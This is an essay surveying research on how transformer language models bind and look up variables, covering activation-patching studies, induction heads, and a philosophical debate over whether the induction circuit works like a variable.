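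Counter-examples in the training data make the shortcut less successful. One per cent was enough to fix copy or reverse detection, and 10 per cent was enough for palindromes. Repetition detection stayed at or below 0.30 even with 10 per cent. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues interpret this as resistance to the abstract rule. But the shortcut still gives the right answer for 90 per cent of those training examples, so training puts only limited pressure on the model to abandon it. The repetition rule is also probably harder to learn because, as they note, a repetition can involve any two positions, while the other detection tasks compare letters in particular positions.

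### Reading by location or comparing embeddings

Without any counter-examples, T5 still followed the instruction to copy or reverse about three-quarters of the time. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues explain this by likening attention by position to location-based memory, where the input position is the address and the letter is the content stored there. To copy a sequence, the model attends to the first input position, writes the letter there, and moves forward one position at each step. To reverse a sequence, it starts at the end and moves backwards.

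On this account, the transformer is the processor in a larger system that uses the input and output as its external memory. The system can manipulate symbols even if the transformer has no such memory inside it. This arrangement isn't possible in classification, because the model answers in a single step and has to keep any intermediate results internally.

The accuracies fit this account, but they don't show that T5 addressed the letters by location. It could also have searched by content. After writing "b", it could have looked for "b" in the input and copied the next letter, or the previous one when reversing. The two methods differ when a letter occurs twice. In "a b a c", a search for "a" finds two possible successors, "b" and "c", but counting positions still works. Comparing results on inputs with and without repeated letters could help tell the methods apart.

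The gap between copying and classification may also have a simpler cause. In the copying task, the instruction word states what to do, so the correct rule is about as easy to learn as the shortcut. In the detection tasks, the model has to work out the class by comparing letters, so the shortcut is much easier to learn.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues are not convinced that T5 learned abstract rules, even with its high zero-shot scores. T5's original training included all the letters, and tokens with similar embeddings can produce similar behaviour without any general rule. Their example uses two tokens with the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0). To check whether the first token matches itself, a model compares 0 with 0 and 1 with 1. For the second token, it makes the same two comparisons in the opposite order. A model that has learned to recognise one repeated token might therefore recognise the other.

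This only works if the model compares the numbers the same way at both places in the vector. Marcus's network learned each digit separately, so it couldn't have transferred a comparison from one place to another. If a model makes the right comparison for every number at every place, it has a general test for sameness, even though the test works on embeddings. The rival explanation is therefore an alternative only if the comparison works for some vectors and not others.

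Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues object more generally to inferring rules from success. A model's success at a task that a rule describes shows that the model contains the rule only if it would have failed without the rule. Nobody knows how well a model without the rule would do, so they consider the evidence inconclusive either way.

### Symbols that never appeared in training

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) set a harder test in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, using symbols absent from all of the model's training. They generate examples from templates with placeholders. One template is a short program that sets α to 1 and β to −1 and then prints α, so the correct label is 1. Another prints β instead, so its label is −1. They replace the placeholders with variable names to make the training examples, then test the model on the same templates with entirely different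 names.

The simplest case has two templates, αα and αβ, with the labels "same" and "different". After training on AA, BB, AB and BA, a model should label CC "same" and CD "different". Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that an ordinary fully connected network can't learn this from any amount of data. For such a network, the similarity of two strings depends on the number of positions where they have the same symbol. CC shares no symbols with the training examples, so it is equally dissimilar to all of them.

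A transformer can also use the relations within each string. For a string of two symbols, these form a two-by-two table, in which an entry is 1 if the two positions hold the same symbol and 0 otherwise. Renaming the symbols doesn't change the table, so the tables for AA, BB and CC are all ones, while those for AB and CD have ones only on the diagonal.

For a simplified transformer, the error on any new string is then at most

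C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with a probability of nearly 1 − δ. Here n is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the names. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any given name appears in an example. With two placeholders and 1,000 equally likely names, each name appears in 2 of every 1,000 examples, so ρ is 500. With only ten names, ρ is 5 and the second term is ten times larger. More examples with the same few names therefore don't guarantee success.

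The proof applies to extremely wide transformers with one layer. Only the final output weights are trained; the attention weights stay random. Random attention is enough because two copies of a symbol have the same vector whatever the symbol is, so whether two symbols match affects the result before any training, and the model only has to learn to use that effect. In experiments with ordinary two-layer transformers, performance on unseen names also improved as the number of examples and names grew.

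### Why copying a new symbol is harder

A model that has learned to recognise sameness can give a familiar answer, such as "same", about a new symbol, but to copy the symbol it has to output something that was never a correct answer in training. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026), which extends Boix-Adserà and colleagues' approach to classification with a logistic loss, draws the same contrast. The renaming condition requires the label "same" to stay unchanged when the symbols get new names, but a copied symbol to change with them.

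Boix-Adserà and colleagues study the simplest copying task, where the input is one symbol and the correct output is the same symbol. A model might train on A, B and C and then have to copy D. The input has only one position to attend to, so success depends entirely on the head's value and output matrices. Training on A, B and C strengthens the connection from each of their embeddings to itself. In a space with many dimensions, the embedding of D is almost at right angles to the others, so this training hardly improves the model's ability to copy D.

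A larger embedding makes this worse. With 65 learned embeddings, a new token's match was at half strength in 128 dimensions, but it would fall to about 6 per cent in 1,024. The same arithmetic applies to copying. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that, as the dimension grows, the start of training reduces the error on an unseen symbol less and less. Their theorem covers only the start of training in a single attention layer, but copying also failed in their experiments as the dimension grew.

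Their remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to two products of weight matrices in each head:

- The product that determines matching becomes W_K W_Qᵀ + aI.
- The product that determines copying becomes W_V W_Oᵀ + bI.

Each head learns its own numbers a and b. The term aI makes every embedding match itself, and bI passes on whatever embedding the head attends to, including that of an unseen symbol. With bI, training on some symbols reduces the error on others even when the embeddings are very large. The changes cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten. They also helped a little with ordinary text, where adding 288 numbers to a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters reduced perplexity from 16.83 to 16.40 on one collection of Wikipedia articles and from 64.00 to 60.46 on a smaller one.

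These terms resemble the diagonal entries in the matrix condition, but they act on embeddings, so two tokens with overlapping embeddings still partially match. The matching term also isn't enough to produce an induction head, because it makes the head attend to earlier copies of the current token and not to the positions after them. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that some heads in a pretrained GPT-2 already have strong diagonals in these products, and that this model learned a template task better than one with random initial weights. They suggest the diagonals may be the reason.

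Identity terms can't separate two symbols that have the same embedding, and training may cause symbols to share one. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that transformers tend to make the embeddings of unseen tokens collapse, along with the vectors that score them as outputs. A model could still distinguish a single unseen variable from all the familiar symbols, but several unseen variables become hard to tell apart, so the model can no longer match or copy any one of them exactly. *To See the Unseen* proposes ways to counteract the collapse, which resolve the difficulties that Boix-Adserà and colleagues' changes have with several unseen variables. Most of its experiments use small models and only propositional logic problems, but it also reports some evidence of collapse in Google's Gemma 3 models, which took considerably longer to fine-tune with unseen tokens.

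## Interventions that show what models use as an address

After reading "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", a model can answer "What does Joe love?" in several ways that all return "jam". It could search for the food that follows "Joe", take the food from the second pair, or search for a label that it has attached to both "Joe" and "jam".

### Activation patching

Activation patching can show whether a model looks up an item by a token, a position or an abstract label. In an ordinary run, all three lead to the same item, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used. With well-chosen texts, a patch makes them lead to different items. A researcher runs the model on two texts and copies part of its internal state from the first run into the second, which then continues. Suppose the copied part contains the cue for a lookup. If the cue is a token, the model should find that token wherever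 it is in the second text. If the cue is a position, the model should return whatever is at that position. If it is an abstract label, the model should return the item that has this label in the second text.

### Labels shared by a name and its attribute

In an early study of this kind, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt told Meta's language model LLaMA 30B that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each name-country pair a binding ID, a label that doesn't depend on the particular name or country, and adds it to its internal states for both. To answer a question about Bob, the model would then look for the country that has Bob's label.

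In one test, researchers replaced the state for "France" with the state for the first country in another text. The model then linked Alice to the new country instead of France, and still linked Bob to Thailand. In a second test, they altered the position information so that the two names swapped places. The model's answers hardly changed, though they should have reversed if it had relied entirely on position.

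Feng and Steinhardt also swapped just the labels. They subtracted the state of the first country in each text from that of the second, then averaged the differences over many texts. Averaging cancelled out the particular countries and left the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the state for "France" and subtracting it from the state for "Thailand" should link Alice to Thailand. They did the same for names.

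| Labels swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy, measured as agreement with the original text, fell almost to zero when only one set of labels changed. It recovered when both sets changed, because each name then had the same label as its original country again. Merely damaging the model's states would not produce this recovery. Using random vectors instead of the label differences had almost no effect.

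This lookup retrieves the country, which the model then converts into its capital, so the answer isn't a direct copy. The question contains Bob's name but not his label, so the account also implies an earlier lookup, in which the model would have to use the name to retrieve the label before using the label to find the country. The experiments examine how the model stores the labels in its states for the context, but don't trace that first lookup.

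Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. Label vectors from one task also worked in other tasks. They also found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Position, name and pointer

The labels are easy to keep apart when a text has only two pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to 20 groups of items and tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The texts themselves came in pairs such as the following, where each entry stands for a statement like "Ann loves ale".

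| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that receives the patch | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Text that supplies it | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They copied the residual stream at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer. Without the patch, the answer to the first text is "tea". With it, there are three other possibilities:

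- "Jam" would mean that the model searched by position, because Ann's pair is second in the text that supplies the patch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" would mean that it searched for Ann's name, which they call the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" would mean that it followed a pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.

Position, name and pointer all contributed, in proportions that depended on where the items were. With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer each favoured one particular group.

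"Position" here means a group's place in the order of groups. Using position in this sense is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the names changed little, because a model could number the pairs as it reads them and keep those numbers when a researcher later alters the information about where the names appear. Searching for such a number is still content-addressable lookup, because the number is part of the stored content.

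The model uses the lexical mechanism mainly when the answer comes last in its group. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can contain a record of "Tim", because attention can copy information from earlier tokens. A question about Tim can then match this record and retrieve "tea". The induction circuit is similar, except that the state at each token records only the token immediately before it.

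"Who loves tea?" is harder because the state at "Tim" can't contain a record of "tea", which the model hasn't read yet. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model would then retrieve this pointer and use it as an address to find "Tim".

They tested this by blocking attention between particular tokens. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the repeated word in the question from attending to its earlier copy and the token after that copy. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came later in its group, accuracy was still 90 per cent after they stopped the word in the question from attending to any item in the list. The word itself was apparently enough of a cue, so the model did not need to retrieve a pointer first.

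A copied pointer is easy to confuse with a copied answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the text that supplied the patch to "cod", a word absent from the text that received the patch. Patching at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", because the pointer matched nothing in the receiving text. Patching one layer later did, because by then the state contained the answer.

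The pointer seems to depend on the answer's identity. In the example, the patched model finds "pie" even though it is in the second pair of one text and the third pair of the other. Unlike a name in an association list, the pointer therefore stops working when the value changes. If "cod" replaces "pie", an old pointer to "pie" matches nothing.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a simple formula, which gives each group i a score:

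score of group i = bell curve centred on P + bonus if i = L + bonus if i = R

P, L and R are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer indicate. The bell curve is widest in the middle of the list, which reproduces the confusion between neighbours. The formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored about 0.95 for agreement with the patched model's probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly less than giving all groups equal probability.

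These figures come from runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms disagree. Normally the mechanisms all indicate the same group, and Gemma answered consistently when the patch made position agree with the name or the pointer. The experiment therefore shows which addresses the model can use, but the share of patched answers that each one determines may not reflect how much the model relies on it in ordinary reading.

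### Following a chain of assignments

In these tasks, the text directly links the item in the question to the answer. In a program with the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, finding the value of z instead takes several steps. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 37.8-million-parameter transformer on programs of 16 such assignments followed by a query. The chain leading to the answer had up to four assignments, and the programs also contained irrelevant chains. The trained model correctly answered the query in over 99.9 per cent of test programs.

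To trace the value, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit in a second run, then copied the model's state from that run into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If the model then answered with the new digit, the copied state must have contained the value. In the example, the value moved from the "8" to the "b" in the second line, then to the "q" in the third, the "z" in the query, and finally the colon after the "z", where the model gives its answer.

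The payload is therefore the digit, which the model copies unchanged from one step to the next. The cue at each step is probably a variable's name. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions in the residual stream that encode digits and 26 that encode variable names. Swapping only the digit directions between two runs changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 per cent.

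Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses the residual stream as addressable memory, meaning that attention heads can read from and write to particular parts of each vector. Their results don't imply numbered locations, since the model could search by name.

This route doesn't require the model to retrieve an address, because every name it has to look up is already in the program. But some of the results suggest that the model can do more than pass the value along one assignment at a time. Although it was trained on chains of at most four assignments, it remained highly accurate on chains of up to 13 if the value wasn't on the first two lines. Passing a value along 13 assignments one at a time would take at least 13 moves, but the model has only 12 layers, each of which can move the value once, so it must take some kind of shortcut. It could, for example, look up q, retrieve the name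 b, and use b as the next cue, which would let it combine several assignments before the value arrives. The patches that changed only the digit would not reveal this, because they trace values, not names.

Wu and colleagues also tried to read the value of every variable from the model's state at the end of each line. Their classifiers recovered the complete set at most 8.9 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the variables it needs. But the attention mask prevents the query from affecting how the model processes earlier lines, so the model can't use the query to select variables at that stage. It may keep the values at many separate positions, where a classifier that reads one vector at a time would miss them.

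The model also learned to select by position. Early in training, it often answered with the number on the first line, which was a good guess because long chains tended to start there. The final model kept this shortcut: when the correct value was on the first line, the first layer usually copied it straight to the final colon. Accuracy on these programs dropped sharply when they were much shorter or longer than those in training, but it held up well when the value was on a later line.

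*Assign and Add* (2026) examines the weights of a related circuit and finds that a small transformer trained on arithmetic with variables assigns values with an induction head. In the first layer, each number attends to the variable before it. This attention depends partly on position and partly on token type, because numbers generally attend more to variables than to other tokens. In the second layer, the matrix that compares variables has a strong identity pattern, so each variable mainly matches itself.

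### Tokens with no fixed meaning

In Wu and colleagues' programs, "8" always means 8. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) kept fixed meanings only for punctuation and the equals sign. They trained a four-layer transformer on facts such as "kc = f", meaning that combining k and c gives f. The letters stand for elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, such as adding hours on a clock. Each letter's meaning changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer what k meant from the other facts in the same sequence.

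Many questions repeat an earlier fact. To find out how the model answers these, Todd and colleagues patched the output of each attention head from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it wasn't. Patching one head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, and patching any other head raised it by no more than 0.08. When the question is "kc =", this one head attends to the answer of an earlier "kc" fact. The address is therefore a pair of letters, whereas the simplest induction head matches only one.

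If the sequence contains only "ck = f", the same head usually attends there instead, with an average effect of 0.48. The answer it finds there is reliably correct only if order doesn't matter, as in addition. In some of the groups, "ck" and "kc" have different answers, but the head still promotes the one it finds. When Todd and colleagues inserted the false fact "kc = j" alongside "kc = f", the head promoted both "j" and "f", so it copies an answer whether or not it is correct. The model doesn't have to retrieve an address, because both letters of the cue are already in the question.

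The same head can also suppress a letter instead of copying it. Every group has an identity element, which leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If d is the identity, the answer to "dp =" is "p". Another head makes both letters in the question more likely, while the head that usually copies attends to earlier facts that involve d and makes "d" less likely.

The model can also work out answers by elimination. Suppose p, q and r are the only elements of a group, and the sequence contains "pp = q" and "pq = r". Combining p with different elements always gives different results, so "pr" can't be q or r and must be p. The sequence doesn't state what "pr" equals, so the model can't find the answer with one lookup.

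Todd and colleagues identified a 16-dimensional part of the model's state that represents which letters belong to the same group. Swapping this part between sequences produced the predicted answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. They had selected the dimensions by training for this result, so the figure is weaker evidence than the effect of the copying head. However, separate classifiers could identify group membership from the same dimensions.

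Because the letters' meanings are random, no letter has the same role throughout training, so the model can't rely on facts about particular letters. But all 16 letters are familiar tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could handle a symbol it has never seen.

### A role as the address

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a pattern that a model can't continue by finding an earlier copy of the last token. They gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples of a rule and the start of a third, all made of random tokens. The rule was either ABA, where the third token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. Marcus and his colleagues used this kind of pattern with infants. The model completed 95 per cent of the sequences correctly.

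Take the ABA examples "dax wug dax" and "fep zup fep", followed by "kib tov". The answer is "kib". An ordinary induction head would search for an earlier "tov", but there isn't one. Yang and colleagues propose three types of head that work in successive stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third token of each complete example with the two before it. At the second "dax", they find the first "dax" and record that it was the first item of its example, without copying the word. They do the same for "fep".
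2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third tokens of the complete examples and retrieve the label "first item", which is a prediction of the role the next token will have.
3. Retrieval heads, in late layers, use this label as a cue. They find the first item of the current example, "kib", and copy it.

The payload of the second stage is an address, which the model uses as the cue for the third. Pointer arithmetic works similarly, but the model passes on a position instead of a role.

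The patching experiment uses an ABB prompt made of the same words: "wug dax dax", "zup fep fep" and "tov kib". Its answer is also "kib", but here "kib" is the second item. If a head's output contains the word "kib", then patching it from the ABB run into the ABA run should not change the model's answer. If the output contains the label "second item", the model should answer "tov", the second item in the ABA prompt. Neither prompt has "tov" as its correct answer, so this result is hard to explain as copying an answer from the other run.

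Yang and colleagues scored each head by its effect on the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

causal score = (logit of "tov" − logit of "kib") after the patch − (the same difference) before it

For example, if the logits for "tov" and "kib" start at 9 and 12, the difference is −3. If the patch changes them to 11 and 10, the difference becomes 1, and the causal score is 4. Relatively few heads had high scores, and they formed early and middle groups, consistent with the first two stages. The researchers found the retrieval heads using a second pair of prompts, which had the same rule but different answers. These heads, whose output carried the answer itself, were in late layers.

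Yang and colleagues found that disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model before the probability reached zero.

They also compared these results with two established ways of classifying heads. Across the whole model, a head's causal score for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.13 with its prefix-matching score, the usual test for ordinary induction heads. The causal score had a correlation of 0.82 with a score for function vectors, which are head outputs that represent the task the examples demonstrate. The weak correlation with prefix matching means that symbolic induction is clearly not the same thing as high prefix matching, though a few heads could still do both kinds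 of induction.

The labels were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two types of head were similar mainly when their tokens had the same role, but also somewhat similar when the tokens themselves were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest this could help explain why a model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter.

The experiment shows that the model retrieves a label rather than the answer token, but the label could identify a variable or just a position within the example. A is always the first item and B always the second, so "the same variable as A" and "the first item" make the same predictions. Adding a filler word to the start of the third example would distinguish these explanations, because A would then be the second item.

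### Tokens and meanings as payloads

A retrieved item may be an exact token or something the model can express in several ways. Feucht and colleagues used patching to distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, which in their study are mainly multi-token words and names. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

The researchers found token induction heads by measuring whether patching a head's output into a new text raised the probability of the next random token. To find concept induction heads, they measured the probability of the token one position later. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", for example, they would patch a head's output at the position just before the word and measure the probability of "ax" after "w". A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax". Heads that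 raised the probability of "ax" had probably retrieved information about the whole word.

In Llama 2 7B, disabling the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but didn't harm its translations. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It could copy lists of English words with either type of head disabled, since both types can copy them. The division was less clear in Pythia, and for words that consisted of a single token.

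Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the word for "child" in Chinese, so the heads had passed on the meaning while the language still came from the second run. Patching the heads that produce function vectors had the opposite effect, changing the language but not the meaning.

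Token induction heads find the next token by matching the one before it, as in the ordinary induction circuit. The address that concept heads use is less clear. They attend to the last token of the word they are about to copy, but the patches replace what the heads have already retrieved without changing what they search for. In a list of translations, the address could be the preceding word's meaning, its place in the list, or both.

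### The addresses compared

| Study | What serves as the address | Does the model copy the payload unchanged? | Does it retrieve an address and reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | A label shared by a name and its attribute | No. It retrieves a country and answers with the capital | Probably, but they did not trace this step |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Place in the list, a word from the question, or a pointer to the answer | Yes | Yes, for the pointer |
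| Wu and colleagues | A variable's name, or the first line of the program | Yes | Not shown, though long chains suggest it might |
| Todd and colleagues | A pair of letters, sometimes in reverse order | Yes, when it copies an earlier fact | No, when it copies an earlier fact |
| Yang and colleagues | A role or place within an example | Yes, in the last stage | Yes |
| Feucht and colleagues, token heads | The preceding token | Yes | No |
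| Feucht and colleagues, concept heads | Not established | No. The meaning stays the same, but the word can change | Not tested |

The clearest results about variables come from the smallest models. Wu and colleagues and Todd and colleagues trained theirs on a single type of problem, so training didn't require these models to learn anything else. Larger models are trained on much more varied data, and their mechanisms may overlap or compete. Yang and colleagues tested only one larger model. Their patches used 20 prompts that it had already answered correctly, so the patching results show how the model succeeds at the task but not what happens when it fails. Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide the best evidence that a result holds across model families and sizes.

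All the prompts were artificial, mostly lists or sentences with a fixed structure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly addressed this by adding unrelated sentences between the groups. The same three mechanisms remained, but as they added more filler, the name influenced the answer less and position influenced it more. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position was almost useless for most groups in the first half of the text. An address that works in a short prompt may therefore be much less reliable in a long document.

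Many of the effects are also partial. For example, the copying head in Todd and colleagues' model raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.48 when the letters were in reverse order, so other parts of the model probably contribute. A patch can also combine states that would never occur together in an ordinary run. If the model gives the predicted answer, that shows the copied state can act as an address, but the model may rely on it less in normal use.

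## Whether the induction circuit supplies a variable

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that the induction circuit contains something that works like a variable. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) lists variable binding among the features that are built into classical architectures but not into standard neural networks. A standard network that binds variables must therefore have learned to do so, and Millière and Buckner offer the induction circuit as an example.

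### A slot for the previous token

Their argument concerns a text of the form A B … A:

1. The previous-token head stores A at B's position, in a particular subspace of the residual stream. A subspace is a set of directions that one head can write to and another can read from. Millière and Buckner call this one the previous_token subspace.
2. The head does this whatever A is. The procedure is therefore non-content-specific in Shea's sense, since it doesn't depend on which contents it connects.
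3. In the next layer, the induction head reads the subspace and uses what is there to find B. The circuit therefore stores information in one step and uses it in another, a distinction that Millière and Buckner consider crucial to computing with variables.
4. The subspace thus works "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program", and the arrangement somewhat resembles indirect addressing.

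Treating all contents alike would not be enough for a variable, because Shea's inference about sparrows does that without one. Piccinini similarly argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that any system flexible enough to perform the same operation regardless of what its input represents can keep roles independent of the items that fill them. The argument therefore depends on the storage as well as the generality.

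Shea's distinction also applies only to states that represent something. According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream theories require such a state to carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. The record of A could plausibly meet all three conditions. Suppose a researcher changes the record at "b" in "a b c a" from "a" to "c". If the circuit works as described, the final "a" will no longer attend to "b", but a "c" in the same place would. The record would be wrong about what came before "b", and that error would cause the model's mistake. However, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, caution that such tests alone don't establish that a state can be correct or incorrect. That requires a theory of what the state is supposed to represent, which usually appeals to what evolution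 or learning selected it for.

The argument also relies on an idealised description of the circuit. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a report on a two-layer model, uses a similar description only as "an initial naive hypothesis". Scherlis likewise found in tests that exact matching explains only part of an induction head's usefulness.

### "Cat" and "dog"

One of Millière and Buckner's own examples makes the circuit look less like a variable. They suggest that after "the cat sat on the mat. The dog", an induction head can predict "sat", even if "dog" never came before "sat" in training. "Dog" doesn't occur earlier in the text, so a search for an exact match would find nothing. The head can find "sat" only if "dog" partly matches the record of "cat". This fits Millière and Buckner's description of induction heads as attending to whichever earlier token is most similar to the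 current one.

Similarity depends on which words are involved. Suppose the vector for "cat" has a dot product of 0.6 with the vector for "dog" and 0.1 with the vector for "invoice", and the match strength is 5. If all the other scores are 0, the head puts about 72 per cent of its attention on "sat" when the last word is "dog", but only 17 per cent when it is "invoice". This is useful for prediction, because "sat" is more likely to follow "dog" than "invoice". But it violates the renaming condition, because exchanging "dog" and "invoice" changes how much attention the head puts on "sat".

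Millière and Buckner could reply that Shea counts some searches by similarity as non-content-specific because they compare every item by the same procedure. That would defend their use of his term, but looking up a variable must also fail when the name has no value. If a program has a value for "cat" and none for "dog", looking up "dog" should not return the value of "cat".

Different heads may be responsible for the two abilities. The claim about arbitrary tokens fits the token induction heads that Feucht and colleagues identified, while the "dog" example seems to fit their concept induction heads better. In an undated abstract for a talk at the Australian National University, Millière says attention enables "a form of fuzzy variable binding". He presents this as an alternative to classical variable binding, so his account doesn't require every match to be exact.

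### Which part is the variable?

In "a b c a", the second position holds the token "b" and a record of the preceding token, "a". Millière and Buckner treat the subspace that holds the record as the variable and "a" as its value (the slot reading). But one could also treat "a" as the name of a variable and "b" as its value (the name reading).

On the slot reading, each position has its own variable, much as a spreadsheet column headed "previous token" has a cell in every row. The induction head starts with "a" and finds the cell that contains it, so it goes from a value to a variable. It then returns "b", which was never that variable's value. Programs sometimes search for the row in which a field has a certain value, so this is a legitimate way to use a variable, but the usual operation is to retrieve a variable's current value.

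On the name reading, the circuit works like an association list in early Lisp. The record and the token form a pair, (a, b). The induction head looks up the name "a" and returns the value "b" without comparing "b" with anything.

| Step | Slot reading: is it blind to the value, "a"? | Name reading: is it blind to the value, "b"? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the previous token | Yes. It stores whatever token came before | Yes. It puts the name "a" beside whatever token is there |
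| Match the current token | No. It selects a position by the value stored there | Yes. It compares only names |
| Copy the token at the match | Not applicable. It copies "b", which is not the slot's value | Yes. It copies whatever token is there |

The matching step is equally sensitive to content on both readings, since it always depends on whether two tokens are the same. The readings differ on whether that content counts as a value or a name. The slot reading explains well how the circuit stores information, but the name reading better explains how the circuit retrieves it.

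Millière's later work on variables fits the name reading. Wu and colleagues, including Millière, describe variables in classical computers as addresses that point to the memory locations of their values. Millière and Buckner base the case for variable binding in their 2026 survey on that study and on Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs. They do not mention induction heads in their discussion of variable binding.

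### Giving A a new value

The two readings have different problems with rebinding. On the slot reading, later text can't change a record, because the attention mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. The record at "b" remains "a" for the rest of the text. If we instead treat "the previous token" as a single variable, it is rebound at every position, but the induction head searches all its past values and not just the current one.

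A text such as "a b d a c e a" is a problem for the name reading. If "a" is a variable, its value is first "b" and then "c", so looking it up at the end should return "c". The induction head finds two records of "a", one at "b" and one at "c". With a match strength of 5 and scores of 0 elsewhere, each gets a weight of about 0.49, so the circuit returns an equal mixture of the old value and the new one.

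An association list avoids this because its search stops at the newest matching pair. Attention compares all positions at once, so no match comes first. A head could favour recent matches by subtracting a penalty from a position's score for each place back. With a penalty of 1, "c" scores 5 − 2 = 3 and "b" scores 5 − 5 = 0, and their weights become 0.89 and 0.04.

But a distance penalty is a poor substitute for overwriting, because the circuit can lose a value that nothing has replaced. Suppose "b" is the only token that has ever followed "a", and it is 20 places back. Its score is 5 − 20 = −15, so it gets less than a millionth of the attention. With this penalty, the match strength would have to exceed 1,000 to keep a value available for 1,000 places.

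A penalty of 0.01 would reduce the necessary match strength to about 15. The scores of two values three places apart would then differ by only 0.03, so the newer one would get 51 per cent of their combined weight. A program's variable avoids this trade-off because it keeps its value until the next assignment, which replaces it completely.

The circuit also counts repetitions. In "a b a b a b a c a", three matches lead to "b" and one to "c", so without a preference for recent matches "b" gets about three-quarters of the weight. This may well be the better answer for predicting text, since "b" has followed "a" three times out of four. But the circuit is estimating what usually follows "a" in the current text, whereas a variable holds the last value assigned to it. The two agree when "a" has had only one successor.

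Results from two trained models also show that a lookup can work well on ordinary cases without giving priority to the newest value. When Todd and colleagues gave their model two conflicting facts about the same pair of letters, its copying head promoted both answers. The model that Wu and colleagues trained went through a phase of favouring early assignments, which is the opposite of what rebinding needs. Neither model directly tests the basic induction circuit.

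### The five requirements applied

| Requirement | Slot reading | Name reading |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform operation | Mostly met. The circuit can record any token, though perhaps not equally clearly | Mostly met. It can match and copy any token, though not always with equal strength |
| Separation of variable from value | Met in storage, but the search selects by value | Partly met. The search ignores the value, but every token is both a name and a value |
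| Rebinding | Not met at any one position, because later text can't change the record | Not met unless something favours the newest match |
| Access on demand | Partly met. Later heads could read the record, but the induction head only compares it | Partly met. A later "a" retrieves "b", but only to predict the next token |
| Indirection | Not met | Not met by the basic circuit |

Where the induction head writes its answer limits which computations can use it. In Millière and Buckner's diagram, the head writes "b" to another subspace, which holds the prediction for the next token, and the output layer turns this into a higher score for "b". In a deeper model, other heads could read "b" from that subspace and use it for something else. The circuit makes this further use possible but doesn't include it. Gallistel and King's ant, by contrast, needs the same stored position for several computations.

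The comparison with indirect addressing is the weakest part of the argument. Indirect addressing takes two lookups, and the first returns the address for the second. The induction circuit performs one search by content. The token "a" is already at the last position, and the record of "a" labels the item that the circuit retrieves rather than referring to an item somewhere else. Pointer arithmetic is much closer to indirect addressing, because it retrieves a position and uses it for a second lookup.

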